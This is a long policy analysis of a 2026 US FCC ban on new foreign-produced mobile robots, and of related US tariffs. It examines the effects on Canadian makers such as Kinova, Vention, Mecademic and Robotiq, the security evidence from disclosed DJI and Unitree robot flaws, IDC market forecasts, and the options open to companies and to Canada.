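Rockwell now has a strong reason to build each new OTTO model in Milwaukee, even if the Ontario factory could build it more cheaply. OTTO's business could then grow while the Ontario factory was left with older models and robots for other countries. The University of Waterloo notes that Clearpath still employs people in the region. Engineers there could design robots for production in Milwaukee, so production jobs are more at risk than engineering jobs.

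### Arms, workstations, grippers and software

The ban does not cover the current products of most major Quebec robotics companies. The Trade Commissioner Service's *Montreal robotics company empowers people* reports that Kinova manufactures in Canada, has about 250 employees, and makes JACO, a wheelchair-mounted arm used by people in more than 40 countries. In June 2026, Kinova announced KIMA, an arm designed specifically for clinics and hospitals (Kinova, 2026). Both arms should qualify for the medical exclusion if the FDA classifies them as medical devices.

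Kinova's research arms are a little more exposed, because researchers sometimes mount them on mobile bases. If Kinova sold a complete mobile robot, it would probably need an exemption and might have to explain its ownership. Hemmadi reported that a 2017 funding round included the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn and a South Korean venture capital firm, and that Ottawa had agreed to contribute $20 million to a later project. Kinova would have to disclose the government money and any investor that still held at least 5%.

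Vention's workstations combine a robot arm with a frame, a computer and software. It buys the arms from manufacturers such as ABB, Fanuc and Universal Robots. A simple workstation costs as little as $50,000, and the chocolate maker Hershey planned to have 15 by the end of 2025 for jobs such as stacking goods on pallets. The listing doesn't cover fixed workstations like these, even if almost every part is foreign. Tariffs threaten Vention more than the FCC does, because much of its revenue comes from the United States.

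Mecademic is even safer under the FCC rules. It makes very small industrial arms for precise work, and Plant Automation Technology's *Mecademic Robotics* reports that the company designs, manufactures and assembles them in Montreal. The arms are stationary, and Ford also reported that stationary industrial robots are exempt.

Robotiq mainly makes workcells, as well as grippers and sensors that attach to other companies' robot arms. The grippers, and any workcell that stays in one place, should be outside the listing. In June 2026, Robotiq launched an AI platform called IQ to help factories set up robots faster, according to Tech Newsday's *Robotiq launches AI platform to speed up robot deployment in factories* (2026).

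Component makers could still lose some business because of the domestic content test. Suppose an American company builds a mobile robot with $20,000 of parts, of which $13,400 (67%) are American. Adding a $1,500 gripper from Quebec raises the total to $21,500 and lowers the American share to 62.3%, which makes the robot foreign-produced. To avoid that, the company might choose an American gripper even if it was worse or more expensive. Makers of fixed robots don't have this reason to change suppliers, so the risk to a company like Robotiq depends on how many of its customers build mobile robots.

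Autonomique has a related problem. BetaKit's *Autonomique says backflipping robots are not the point* reported that the company was deploying its AI to direct partly humanoid robots at an Ontario plant of the car-parts maker F&P. The listing doesn't cover the AI on its own, but The Robot Report described plans to roll out both Autonomique's AI and its robots at other sites of F&P's parent company, F.tech. If those sites included American factories, the robots would need to be domestic, previously authorized or exempt.

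Autonomique's AI can run on different makes of robot, so the company could get around the ban by using an American machine in Ohio and a foreign one in Ontario. This would take engineering time and might reduce performance, but the company wouldn't need to build a factory.

### Predicted and actual losses

The warnings in Smith's article were predictions. None of the four people interviewed reported a canceled order, a layoff or a decision to relocate because of the ban. TP7 came closest to reporting an actual effect, since it had robots in American pilot projects but could not legally start selling them. Even so, it was losing future sales rather than existing ones, and Fox was still working out what to do.

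Several Canadian companies had expanded in the United States before the ban, so their presence there isn't evidence that it drove them out of Canada. Rockwell opened the Milwaukee line and announced its Wisconsin factory in 2025. In February 2026, Mecademic said it would invest heavily in the American, European and Asia-Pacific markets and pay for a new headquarters. The ban doesn't cover its arms. A relocation could be attributed to the ban only if the company changed its plans after July.

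Losses in the first few months were unlikely to be large, because the ban leaves older models on the market. If Tamarack Robotics, the invented Ontario company, earns $10 million a year, including $7 million from selling the T1 in the United States, it loses none of that on the day of the ban. But if it had expected the new T2 to bring in half of its American revenue by 2028, it could be losing up to $3.5 million a year by then, minus whatever it earns from selling more T1s.

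The damage to start-ups could come sooner but be harder to see. An investor who decides against funding a Canadian robot maker rarely announces it, and a founder who sets up in Boston instead of Vancouver may never be counted among the companies that left. Newsroom America reports that new US duties on some Canadian goods took effect on 30 October. These make it even harder to tell how much of any later decline is due to the FCC. Mirsee's launch will be easier to interpret. If its production humanoid goes on sale in Canada in 2027 but not in the United States, and Mirsee has no exemption, the ban will be the obvious explanation.

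## The arguments for and against covering allied countries

The US government has two security reasons for blocking new foreign robots: outsiders could hack them, and foreign suppliers could stop deliveries in a crisis. It also wants companies to build more robots in American factories. Its evidence on hacking comes from Chinese robots and does little to justify a ban on Canadian ones. The manufacturing goal does apply to Canada, and it is probably the main reason the rule has no exception for allies.

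### The government's case

Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the ban, argues that robots are a special risk because they sense their surroundings constantly, take commands over a network and move through the physical world. A hacked security camera lets an intruder watch a factory, while a hacked robot might also let them map the building, block an aisle or damage a machine. Alden thinks that requiring companies to keep robot data in the United States wouldn't be enough, because someone abroad could still withhold updates, switch the robots off or take control of them.

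The agencies behind the July determination made much the same argument. The FCC's fact sheet includes their warning that hostile actors could use the robots' data to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots."

The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* summarizes other parts of the determination. Many robots carry lidar, thermal cameras and microphones, which can produce detailed maps that a foreign intelligence service would value. Some foreign jurisdictions also prohibit companies from telling customers about security flaws, so those governments could exploit a flaw before customers knew about it. That complaint is most likely aimed at China.

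The agencies' supply argument, according to The Decoder, is that a handful of countries increasingly dominate the production of robots and of parts such as actuators, batteries and sensors. Some of those countries have repeatedly been willing to disrupt US supply chains during political tensions. A warehouse company with 500 foreign robots would be in trouble if it could no longer get spare parts, even if nobody attacked its network.

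Alden also defends the ban's timing. The United States let foreign telecommunications equipment become deeply embedded in its networks, and Alden expects blocking new robots now to cost far less than replacing millions of them later. This argument is strong for humanoids, which few American companies use yet, but weaker for robot vacuums, which are already common in American homes.

### The security evidence

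The determination cites three incidents, according to K&L Gates. The most recent is an early 2026 flaw in household robots, and the details match a flaw in the Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal was only trying to steer a new Romo with a PlayStation controller. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the digital token that proved ownership of that one vacuum. But the servers treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

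Azdoufal could have spied on strangers' homes but reported the flaw to The Verge instead. The figure of 7,000 robots is worldwide, although K&L Gates at one point places them all "inside American homes". DJI launched the Romo in China and was still expanding to other countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, so the number in the United States was probably much smaller. The article also reproduced a post from 11 February that put the total above 10,000 and confirmed that DJI had fixed the flaw.

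The other two incidents involved Unitree, the Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, had found an apparent backdoor (a hidden means of access) in Unitree's Go1 robot dog. Anyone who came across a public web interface could see the robots' locations and camera feeds without logging in. They could also control a robot if its owner hadn't changed the default password. The researchers discovered this while experimenting with their own Go1s and confirmed it by testing each other's. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point.

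Makris told Axios that the pair couldn't say whether Unitree had intended to spy on customers or had written sloppy software. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the breach intentional, though the evidence didn't establish that. Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained a management key, that it had shut the service down and that its newer models were unaffected.

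In September 2025, however, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a serious flaw in those newer models. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi, and it let an attacker within range take complete control of two models of robot dog and two humanoids. The attacker could then program the robot to find and infect other Unitree robots nearby. This is the basis for the determination's warning of a "humanoid botnet", a network of hijacked robots. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May and published their findings after the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

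Researchers have also found a Unitree G1 humanoid sending data to outside servers without notifying its owner. In a ten-minute recording described in *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), the robot transmitted a status report every 300 seconds, so the recording captured only two or three reports. They covered the battery, the temperature and force at each joint, and which services were running. The robot could in principle also have sent video and sound from its cameras and microphones, but the researchers couldn't confirm that it did. The summary of a longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted, but the more cautious account is safer to rely on. According to The Decoder, Unitree has stressed that its robots' data stays in the United States.

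These findings show that two Chinese companies sold robots with serious security flaws and that one of them responded badly to warnings, but not that the Chinese government used the flaws. Supporters of the ban can reasonably answer that a government with secret access to American robots would save it for a crisis.

### How much of this applies to a Canadian robot?

One security argument clearly doesn't apply to Canada. In *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), Robert Little, the former Novanta strategist, explained why the administration might not want to ban only particular Chinese brands. The Chinese government has authority over every company operating in China, he said, so the risk extends beyond any one of them. This is a good reason to cover all Chinese robot makers, but not to cover a Canadian-owned company with a factory in Ontario.

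Poor security is a wider problem in robotics. Mayoral-Vilches writes that companies often ship insecure robots, and that by 2020 researchers had classified more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in robotic systems. He told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are cheap and easy to get. The magazine expects similar flaws to turn up in other companies' robots. The Chinese share of known incidents therefore partly reflects which robots people have tested.

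Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues even rated the G1's security as much more mature than the industry average. That rating is somewhat doubtful because they credit the G1 with having no hard-coded secrets in its software, although they had found encryption keys built into every unit. Mayoral-Vilches' company, Alias Robotics, also developed the security software the paper recommends as a defense.

A Canadian robot could therefore have a flaw as bad as the Romo's, but so could an American one. The listing would keep Canadian robots off the market even if they were well protected, and it would do nothing about poorly protected robots made in the United States. If hacking were the only concern, it would make more sense to require every robot to meet a security standard, wherever it was built.

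The supply argument applies to some Canadian robots, especially those with many Chinese parts. If China stopped exporting motors, a Vancouver start-up that depended on them would have no robots to sell to American factories. But the domestic content test doesn't measure dependence on China. A robot made in Michigan with 34% Chinese parts can pass it through 2028, while one made in Ontario with no Chinese parts fails.

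Canada, like any foreign country, could also interrupt supplies, in a trade dispute or because it needed the robots itself. The risk is smaller than with China, though, because Canada doesn't dominate the production of robots or their parts, and American buyers could more easily find another supplier.

### Why the rule covers every country

The determination's argument for domestic production applies to allies as much as to rivals, since importing robots from Canada doesn't move production to the United States, however secure the robots are. Engadget's *The US is banning foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters* quotes the determination's statement that, as the country comes to depend on robots, it needs "a secure domestic supply chain and industrial base". The article also reports that the government tied the ban to its 2025 national security strategy, which calls for bringing industrial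 production back to the United States, particularly in critical and emerging technologies.

The determination, as quoted by K&L Gates, describes exemptions as helping producers "while they work to onshore manufacturing" and address security concerns. Sidley calls the exemption process industrial policy. Alden, who supports the rule, says it "is more ambitious than China de-risking" because it covers all foreign production, and that the Department of War probably had industrial policy in mind.

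If the aim is to get factories built in the United States, an exception for Canada would weaken the rule. Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a factory in Windsor, Ontario, or across the river in Detroit. Under the present rule, only the Detroit factory could make new models for American customers without an exemption. If Canada were exempt, the company might choose Windsor and sell to both countries from there.

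An exception based only on where a company assembles its robots would also be easy to abuse. A Chinese manufacturer could ship nearly complete humanoids to Ontario, fit the arms there and call them Canadian. The government could prevent this by checking ownership, software and parts, but that would require a more complicated rule than the current one.

Companies from allied countries have some advantage when they apply for exemptions. The law firm Skadden expects an applicant's nationality and ownership to be key factors (*FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, 2026). Morrison Foerster considers an application highly unlikely to succeed if the applicant's supply chain depends significantly on China, even with a large commitment to build in the United States.

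In practice, the rule may treat Canada much better than China, but a Canadian company will still need the factory plan even if its security record is excellent. The Verge, as cited by The Decoder, criticizes the process for including no security questions, only questions about where a company designs and builds its robot and whether it will manufacture in the United States. This is a little unfair, since the application also covers ownership and software, but none of the disclosures Skadden lists tests whether the robot resists hacking.

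### Narrower alternatives

The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles is the closest model for a ban that exempts allies, because it restricts only software and connectivity hardware with links to China or Russia. According to Sidley, the robot definition draws on that rule, which covers the same type of networked machine full of sensors.

A similar rule for robots would have little effect on a Canadian company without such links. TP7, the start-up that buys Chinese parts, might have to replace a Chinese modem but could probably keep its Chinese motors. But American robot users would still depend on China for the motors, and the rule would do nothing to bring factories to the United States.

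Congress has considered an even narrower restriction. The Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act, or GUARD Act, would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots made by "foreign adversaries", including China. According to Cleary Trade Watch, the bill wouldn't affect private purchases or other kinds of mobile robot, and it excludes permanently installed industrial robots and assistive medical devices.

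The GUARD Act is section 163 of H.R. 8800, the annual defense authorization bill, which the House passed on 22 July 2026, six days before the FCC listing. The bill still needed final passage when Cleary Trade Watch wrote about it after the listing. The firm expected the provision to have limited practical effect because the Pentagon already had other purchasing restrictions.

The table compares how the three measures would treat a new humanoid that a Canadian-owned company builds in Ontario without Chinese or Russian technology.

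| Measure | Countries covered | What it restricts | Effect on the Ontario humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC robot listing | Every foreign country | Commercial sale of new models | No commercial sales without an exemption |
| Commerce's vehicle rule, if extended to robots | China and Russia | Software and connectivity hardware | Free to sell |
| GUARD Act provision | Foreign adversaries, including China | Pentagon purchases of humanoids | Free to sell, including to the Pentagon |

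The FCC listing stops a private warehouse from buying the Ontario humanoid but doesn't stop the Pentagon from buying a Chinese one. If security were the main concern, it would be odd to leave out government buyers, who handle some of the country's most sensitive information. The GUARD Act would restrict almost the opposite set of purchases, which would partly close that gap.

### What American buyers could lose

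Matthew Lowe warns that American factories would lose good tools and become less competitive. This is plausible for a factory that wants a new foreign robot with no American equivalent, but it matters less for factories that use fixed arms or are content with an older mobile model. Lowe's company, ZeroKey, also has an interest in manufacturers continuing to buy.

The market research firm IDC has published the most detailed estimate of the ban's effect on buyers. *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) compares IDC's published forecast for the US market with a worst-case scenario in which the ban stays in place until 2030. The comparison covers only household cleaning robots, professional and commercial robots, and humanoids. The table shows how far sales in the scenario fall below the published forecast.

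| Type of robot | Shortfall in 2027 | Shortfall in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Household cleaning | 4% | 18% |
| Professional and commercial | 29% | 43% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 58% |
| All three combined | About 4% | 18% |

IDC expects the combined market to grow by about 9% a year under the ban instead of 13%. It estimates that revenue from 2026 to 2030 will be more than $6 billion lower than it would have been without the ban, including more than $2 billion in 2030 alone.

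Some accounts misdescribe the 58% figure for humanoids, which has become the best-known result. Koetsier (2026), in *FCC Robot Ban Cuts US Humanoid Robot Revenue 58%*, presents it as a loss of revenue, but in IDC's article it appears to be a loss of units. The revenue loss in 2030 is even larger, at nearly four-fifths. If IDC had expected companies to sell 1,000 humanoids for $50 million in 2030, they would sell 420 for a little over $10 million in its scenario. The average price would fall by about half, which is surprising for a ban that keeps out cheap Chinese models. Discounts on aging models might explain the drop, but IDC doesn't say.

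In its forecast, IDC assumes that foreign companies will keep selling previously authorized models and update their software and "hardware configurations" without applying for new authorizations. The FCC's current waiver doesn't cover hardware changes, so IDC may have underestimated the losses. IDC also assumes that American humanoid makers won't reach mass production until the end of 2028. The losses could be smaller if those companies scaled up sooner, or if the Department of War exempted many foreign models.

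IDC's 58% figure is a forecast for robot sales in the United States, including sales by Chinese companies, which the ban is partly meant to reduce. It therefore doesn't measure losses to American manufacturers. The direct harm is to American customers who wanted the robots. American manufacturers could be hurt too, because they rely on Chinese motors and batteries, which count against them in the content test.

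IDC also expects Chinese companies to sell more commercial robots and humanoids in Europe and other open markets. If Canada were one of those markets, Canadian robot makers could face more Chinese competition at home just as they lost access to American customers.

### Would the ban help American robot makers?

American robotics companies disagree about the ban. In August, the Boston non-profit MassRobotics surveyed 14 companies, from one-person start-ups to organizations with more than 200 people. Demaitre (2026) reported in *MassRobotics shares member survey results around FCC restrictions* that 43% called the ban beneficial or very beneficial, 43% called it detrimental or very detrimental, and 14% expected no impact.

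MassRobotics also asked the companies how the ban would affect their fundraising and product plans, whether they planned to move production to the United States, and what support they needed. Four of the 14 planned to move production but hadn't started. The most common request was for a vetted network of American suppliers. Some companies worried about Chinese retaliation, and others about losing out to foreign competitors that already had American factories.

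The sample is far too small to measure opinion across the industry, since one company changing its mind would shift the result by seven percentage points. The split still followed a useful pattern, in which companies that already manufactured in the United States tended to see an advantage, while those that depended even partly on foreign suppliers tended to see a costly disruption. One company expected "a severe positive boost", while another said it would have to move its headquarters to the United States.

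The loudest supporters also have something to gain. On 30 July, the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026) collected praise from politicians, think tanks and companies. Boston Dynamics, whose robot dog Spot competes with Unitree's, called the decision "bold leadership" in support of the domestic industry. Evan Beard, who runs the American robot maker Standard Bots, said it would stop subsidized foreign robots from dominating the market the way foreign companies had dominated solar power. Standard Bots had raised $200 million for expansion the month before, and told Demaitre in July that it had argued for this kind of action at the White House and in Congress.

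This lobbying focused largely on China. In testimony to Congress in April, Robbins (2026), head of the uncrewed vehicle trade group AUVSI, cited earlier testimony by Boston Dynamics at a hearing about Unitree and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Several of the statements the FCC collected also refer to adversaries, and none mentions a danger from allies. But a rule covering every country gives American companies more protection than one covering only China.

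Alden argues that no American company can rationally invest in a cheap humanoid for researchers while it has to compete with Chinese companies that benefit from subsidies, low wages and Shenzhen's dense network of suppliers. If new Chinese models can't be sold commercially, investors have more reason to finance an "American Unitree". Early sales would help that company pay for a larger factory, and making more robots would lower the cost of each one.

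Opponents doubt that customers and suppliers will be ready in time. Georg Stieler, a robotics adviser, told Demaitre that the ban could cut start-ups and researchers off from future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. Alden thinks the concern about research is unfounded because laboratories can still import thousands of units of a model for testing and development. That is a fair answer for researchers, but it doesn't help start-ups that want to add their own software to cheap Chinese robots and sell them.

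Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis thinks the ban is more likely to hold back the American humanoid industry than to help it. Cheap Chinese robots at promotional events have been introducing Americans to the technology, which could create customers for American makers too. The ban could also hinder American companies that want to manufacture abroad.

Both sides use drones as a precedent. In the FCC's collection, Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations called the December drone listing "a shot in the arm" for the American industry and saw the same potential in robotics. Stieler pointed out that after years of restrictions on Chinese drones, the United States still had no competitive maker of mass-market consumer drones, and the American company Skydio had left that market in 2023. Both may be right, because protection can attract investment in expensive professional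 machines without producing a cheap one for consumers.

Finding American parts may be the hardest problem. IDC's follow-up article, *FCC Robotics Ban* (2026), argues that "made in America" usually means assembled in America from foreign parts, and predicts that this will continue for the foreseeable future. The 65% content requirement is supposed to change that, but nobody makes American motors in sufficient quantity. Alden proposes that the Department of War exempt American-assembled robots with parts from secure allied suppliers, provided that the maker plans to switch to American parts as they become available.

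That proposal could help a Canadian motor maker, at least for a few years, but not Canadian companies that build complete robots. Yet these robot builders have none of the advantages that Alden says make Chinese competitors so hard to beat. Mirsee, the Ontario humanoid maker, can't draw on Chinese subsidies or Shenzhen's wages, so an American company needs much less protection from it. Ariyan Kabir, who runs the American company GrayMatter Robotics, supports the ban but wants a market in which "American and allied manufacturers compete to produce the world's best robotics". In *GrayMatter Robotics CEO*, Kabir (2026) warns that protection only gives companies time and shouldn't become an excuse for weaker competition.

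## Tariffs on robots and on Canadian goods

A tariff makes a foreign robot more expensive, while the FCC listing keeps new foreign models off the US market unless they get an exemption. Suppose Tamarack Robotics, the invented Ontario company, ships its older T1 to an Ohio warehouse at a declared value of $50,000. Under a 15% tariff, the importer owes US customs $7,500. Tamarack can still sell the robot by charging the customer more or accepting a lower profit. It can't sell its new T2 in the US without an exemption, even if it pays the tariff.

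Tariffs can also apply to products that the listing doesn't cover, such as fixed arms and grippers. Customs officers consider what a product is and where it comes from, not whether the FCC authorized the model before 28 July.

### The robotics investigation

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that the Commerce Department has found to threaten national security. Commerce began investigating robots, industrial machinery and their parts on 2 September 2025 but did not announce it for more than three weeks. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Comments Sought in US Section 232 Investigation of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2025) quotes Commerce's description of the goods: "robots and programmable, computer-controlled mechanical systems". This description is much broader than the FCC's category of mobile ground robots.

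The tariff investigation worried Canadian companies well before the FCC acted. Bloomberg Government's *3M's Robotics Supplier Says New Tariffs Will Hurt US Factories* (2025) reported in October that the investigation had created uncertainty in the industry, using Vention as its main example.

Commerce had up to 270 days to finish its investigation, which White & Case's *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery* calculated as May 2026 at the latest. It seems to have missed that date. According to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), the Commerce secretary reported to the president within the 90 days before the proclamation of 28 October, so on 30 July at the earliest, two days after the FCC listing.

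### The proclamation of 28 October

President Trump accepted the finding that these imports "threaten to impair the national security of the United States" but imposed no tariff. The administration's main concern is that American companies don't make enough of the machines the country needs to build aircraft, ships and munitions (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says*). The proclamation also refers to cybersecurity flaws in components from "certain foreign entities", without naming them.

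It covers robots, industrial machinery, and parts for both. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026), the government singled out humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous ground vehicles as directly supporting the US military. The FCC has already listed many of the same machines, so a previously authorized Canadian robot could eventually face a robotics tariff while its newer version remained banned.

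For now, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer must negotiate with trading partners of their choice and update the president within 180 days, by 26 April 2027. No tariff starts automatically if that date passes without a deal. If the talks fail or an agreement doesn't work, the president may impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a program to encourage investment in American production.

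This was the third time in about three months that Trump had chosen talks over tariffs after a Section 232 investigation. The earlier two cases involved wind turbines and commercial aircraft. Ash Sharma of Interact Analysis told reporters that the proclamation showed where policy was heading but shouldn't be mistaken for a robot tariff, according to 商傳媒.

The administration has a practical reason to hesitate, because American factories need imported machines, including the factories that would build American robots. Sun (2026) estimates in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it used in 2025. Domestic output would have to grow by 63% to 83% to replace those imports at the same level of demand. A tariff imposed before then would raise the cost of moving production to the United States.

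Sun reported on 17 November that the government still hadn't set any new tariff, and there was no sign of one by early December.

### What it offers Canada

The proclamation doesn't name any country, so it gives Canada no exemption or promise of talks. It also doesn't settle how a future tariff would treat robots that qualify under CUSMA, the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico.

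Earlier Section 232 tariffs have treated Canada very differently from one industry to the next. EDC's *Fact sheet* (2026), from the federal agency Export Development Canada, sets out the rates at the end of July:

- Car parts that qualify under CUSMA generally pay nothing.
- Softwood lumber pays 10%, and CUSMA doesn't help.
- Patented drugs face a 100% tariff, with lower rates for the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Britain, but not for Canada.

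The drug tariff would be the worst model for Canadian robot makers. Under it, Mecademic could pay far more than a Japanese competitor to ship a similar arm to the United States. A tariff modeled on the car-parts tariff would do little harm to Canadian companies whose robots qualified under CUSMA.

### Industrial robots already face a metals tariff

The United States has no specific tariff on robotics, but it charges a tariff on some robots because it treats them as products made largely of steel. The White House's *Annex III* (2026) lists "Industrial robots", under tariff code 8428.70.00, among the steel products whose tariff it has cut from 25% to 15% until 31 December 2027. The tariff applies to the whole value of the robot, not just its steel. According to EDC, the 15% rate is the same for all countries, with no further discount for CUSMA goods on this list.

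The duty applies only if the relevant metal makes up at least 15% of a product's weight, according to the aluminum trade group AEC (2026). Industrial robots are on the steel list but not the aluminum one, so only their steel seems to count. An arm made mostly of aluminum and carbon fiber might therefore be exempt, but its maker would need to weigh the steel in the motors, gears and bearings to be sure.

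The same annex lists parts for lifting and handling machines, the product family that includes code 8428.70.00. An importer could owe a 15% tariff on a Quebec gripper if customs classified it as one of those parts and it contained enough metal.

Duties on parts also lower the American share of a robot assembled in the United States. A 15% duty on all foreign parts would cut the Michigan robot's American share from 70% to 67%, still just enough to pass the FCC's domestic content test through 2028.

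Mobile robots are harder to classify. The White House's *Annex I-C* (2026) covers electric "self-propelled works trucks" fitted with lifting and handling equipment. That could include warehouse robots that lift pallets, depending on how customs classifies each model.

CUSMA does help with trucks of this kind. Under the June proclamation in the Federal Register's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* (2026), a qualifying Canadian truck pays 25% only on the part of its value that doesn't come from American-made parts, with a minimum of 15% overall:

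*duty = 25% × (total value − value of US-made parts), but at least 15% of total value*

The tariff on a $50,000 truck with $10,000 of American parts is 25% of the remaining $40,000, or $10,000. With $20,000 of American parts, the tariff is $7,500, which is the 15% minimum, so adding more wouldn't lower it. If a Canadian truck at the same price doesn't qualify under CUSMA, the tariff is the full 25%, or $12,500.

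Unlike the FCC test, this formula rewards a Canadian manufacturer for buying American parts and assembling them in Ontario.

### The 50% duties on Canadian goods

A separate set of duties, imposed under Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, applies only to Canadian goods. Section 338 allows the president to tax imports from a country that discriminates against American commerce. No president had used it before July 2026, according to *US Announces 50% Tariff on Select Imports from Canada Using Section 338*, published by the machinery trade group PMMI.

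On 20 July, Trump signed three proclamations imposing an additional 50% duty on listed Canadian products, in response to Canada's treatment of American alcohol, dairy products and motor vehicles. The Federal Register's *Imposing Additional Duties To Offset Canadian Discrimination* (2026) contains the proclamation on vehicles. According to Thomson Reuters' *Section 338 additional duties*, that proclamation's list includes furniture, textiles, cement and sporting goods, but no passenger cars or car parts.

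CBP's *GUIDANCE*, a notice from the US customs agency, applies the duties to goods entering from 22 August. Some accounts imply that the duties began on 30 October, but that is when the government revised the list of covered goods. Newsroom America's *Trump Reshuffles Section 338 Canada Tariff List* (2026) reports that this revision removed 22 tariff codes and added about 100, following an earlier revision in September. The rate stayed at 50%, and products that qualify under CUSMA are not exempt.

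It is unclear whether the list includes any robots or robot parts. EDC shows that the July vehicle list draws on chapters 84 and 85 of the tariff schedule, which contain most machines and electrical equipment. PMMI found that it left out most packaging and food-processing machinery but included a few types. The 30 October additions that Newsroom America mentions include air conditioners, carpets and cocoa products, but no robots. These examples don't rule out robots. To find out, an exporter would need to check the current official annexes for its product's exact eight-digit code, starting with 8428.70.00 for a handling robot.

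A robot subject to the metals tariff may be exempt from the Section 338 duty, because the July proclamations don't apply that duty to goods already subject to Section 232 duties. But the White House's *Annex I* (2026), which lists the September additions, mentions an exception only for civil aircraft and their parts. Newsroom America, drawing on the logistics company Flexport, reports that the 50% duty is charged on top of Section 232 tariffs and gives the example of a chest freezer that became subject to both on 30 October. Most likely, the exemption still covers goods on the original list but not the later additions. If so, a robot subject to the metals tariff could be subject to both duties if it were added to the list now.

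The list could also shrink or disappear. The first lawsuit against the Section 338 duties was before the US Court of International Trade in late October.

### What one Canadian robot would pay

The table shows the duty on Tamarack's T1, assuming it is worth $50,000, contains $10,000 of American parts and qualifies under CUSMA. Because the T1 is invented, the table covers three ways customs might treat it. The table also includes a 10% duty that the United States introduced on 24 July under Section 301, another trade law, after investigations into forced labor. That duty applies to goods from 60 economies, including Canada, but exempts goods that qualify under CUSMA.

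| Measure | Industrial robot, mostly steel | Lifting truck, mostly steel | Industrial robot with very little steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metals tariff, Section 232 | $7,500 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Forced-labor duty, Section 301 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Robotics tariff, Section 232 | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| **Total if the Section 338 list doesn't include it** | **$7,500** | **$10,000** | **$0** |
| Extra if the Section 338 list includes it | $0 or $25,000 | $0 or $25,000 | $25,000 |

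The robot with very little steel has the lowest total tariff, but it is the least protected from Section 338 tariffs because it doesn't qualify for the exception for goods already charged a Section 232 tariff. It also depends most on its CUSMA paperwork. If it didn't qualify under CUSMA, the importer would generally owe the 10% forced-labor duty, or $5,000.

The duty on a mostly steel industrial robot is due to go back up to 25% when the reduced metals rate ends after 31 December 2027, even if the government does nothing more. The duty on the T1 would be $12,500, so Tamarack would be paying more to sell an aging design that it couldn't replace.

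A robotics tariff might not be added to the metals tariff. Cars and semiconductors that are subject to their own Section 232 tariff are exempt from the metals tariff, and the government could apply the same rule to robots. With a 25% robotics tariff in 2028, the tariff on the T1 would then stay at $12,500. If the government charged both, the total would be $25,000, half the value of the robot.

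## What companies and the Canadian government can do

A Canadian company with a new mobile robot can move production, change the product or find other customers, all without the Department of War's permission. The Canadian government can ask the US government for an exemption, bring a trade case or help companies sell more robots in Canada.

### Building in the United States

A robot manufactured in the United States with enough American parts isn't foreign-produced, so its maker doesn't need an exemption. Manufacturing there is the most reliable way to reach American customers, and usually the most expensive. Rockwell could build OTTO robots in Milwaukee because it already had its headquarters there, but most Canadian start-ups have no American plant.

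Hiring an American manufacturer costs less at the start. *Robotics firms want in on Canada's defence spending spree* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Cellula Robotics, a British Columbia maker of underwater robots, has found a US partner to build its vehicles for American customers. The partner hadn't begun production by October 2025. The ban came later and doesn't cover underwater vehicles, but a maker of ground robots could use the same arrangement.

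Suppose Tamarack Robotics, the invented Ontario company, could either build a $2 million production line in Ohio or pay a contractor $3,000 more per robot than the line would cost to run. At 100 robots a year, the line would take almost seven years, or about 670 robots, to pay for itself. A small company would probably do better with the contractor, provided the robot still passed the domestic content test.

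A company that moves all its production to the United States could lose customers elsewhere. Cellula's president, Eric Jackson, told Hemmadi that some European clients didn't want American-made equipment. Keeping a production line in Canada for Europe would solve that problem, but the company would then have two small factories instead of one larger one.

Canadian companies may also have to compete for American parts. RoboStore, formerly the main North American distributor of Unitree's robots, now plans to make its own robots on Long Island, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China's most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). It will need American motors and sensors to pass the content test, as will every other company that switches to making robots in the United States.

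### Waiting or redesigning

A company's cheapest option is to keep selling an older model, although it may need a waiver to replace hardware such as a discontinued processor. The waiver the FCC granted in October suggests the agency will allow some exceptions, but a company can't count on getting one.

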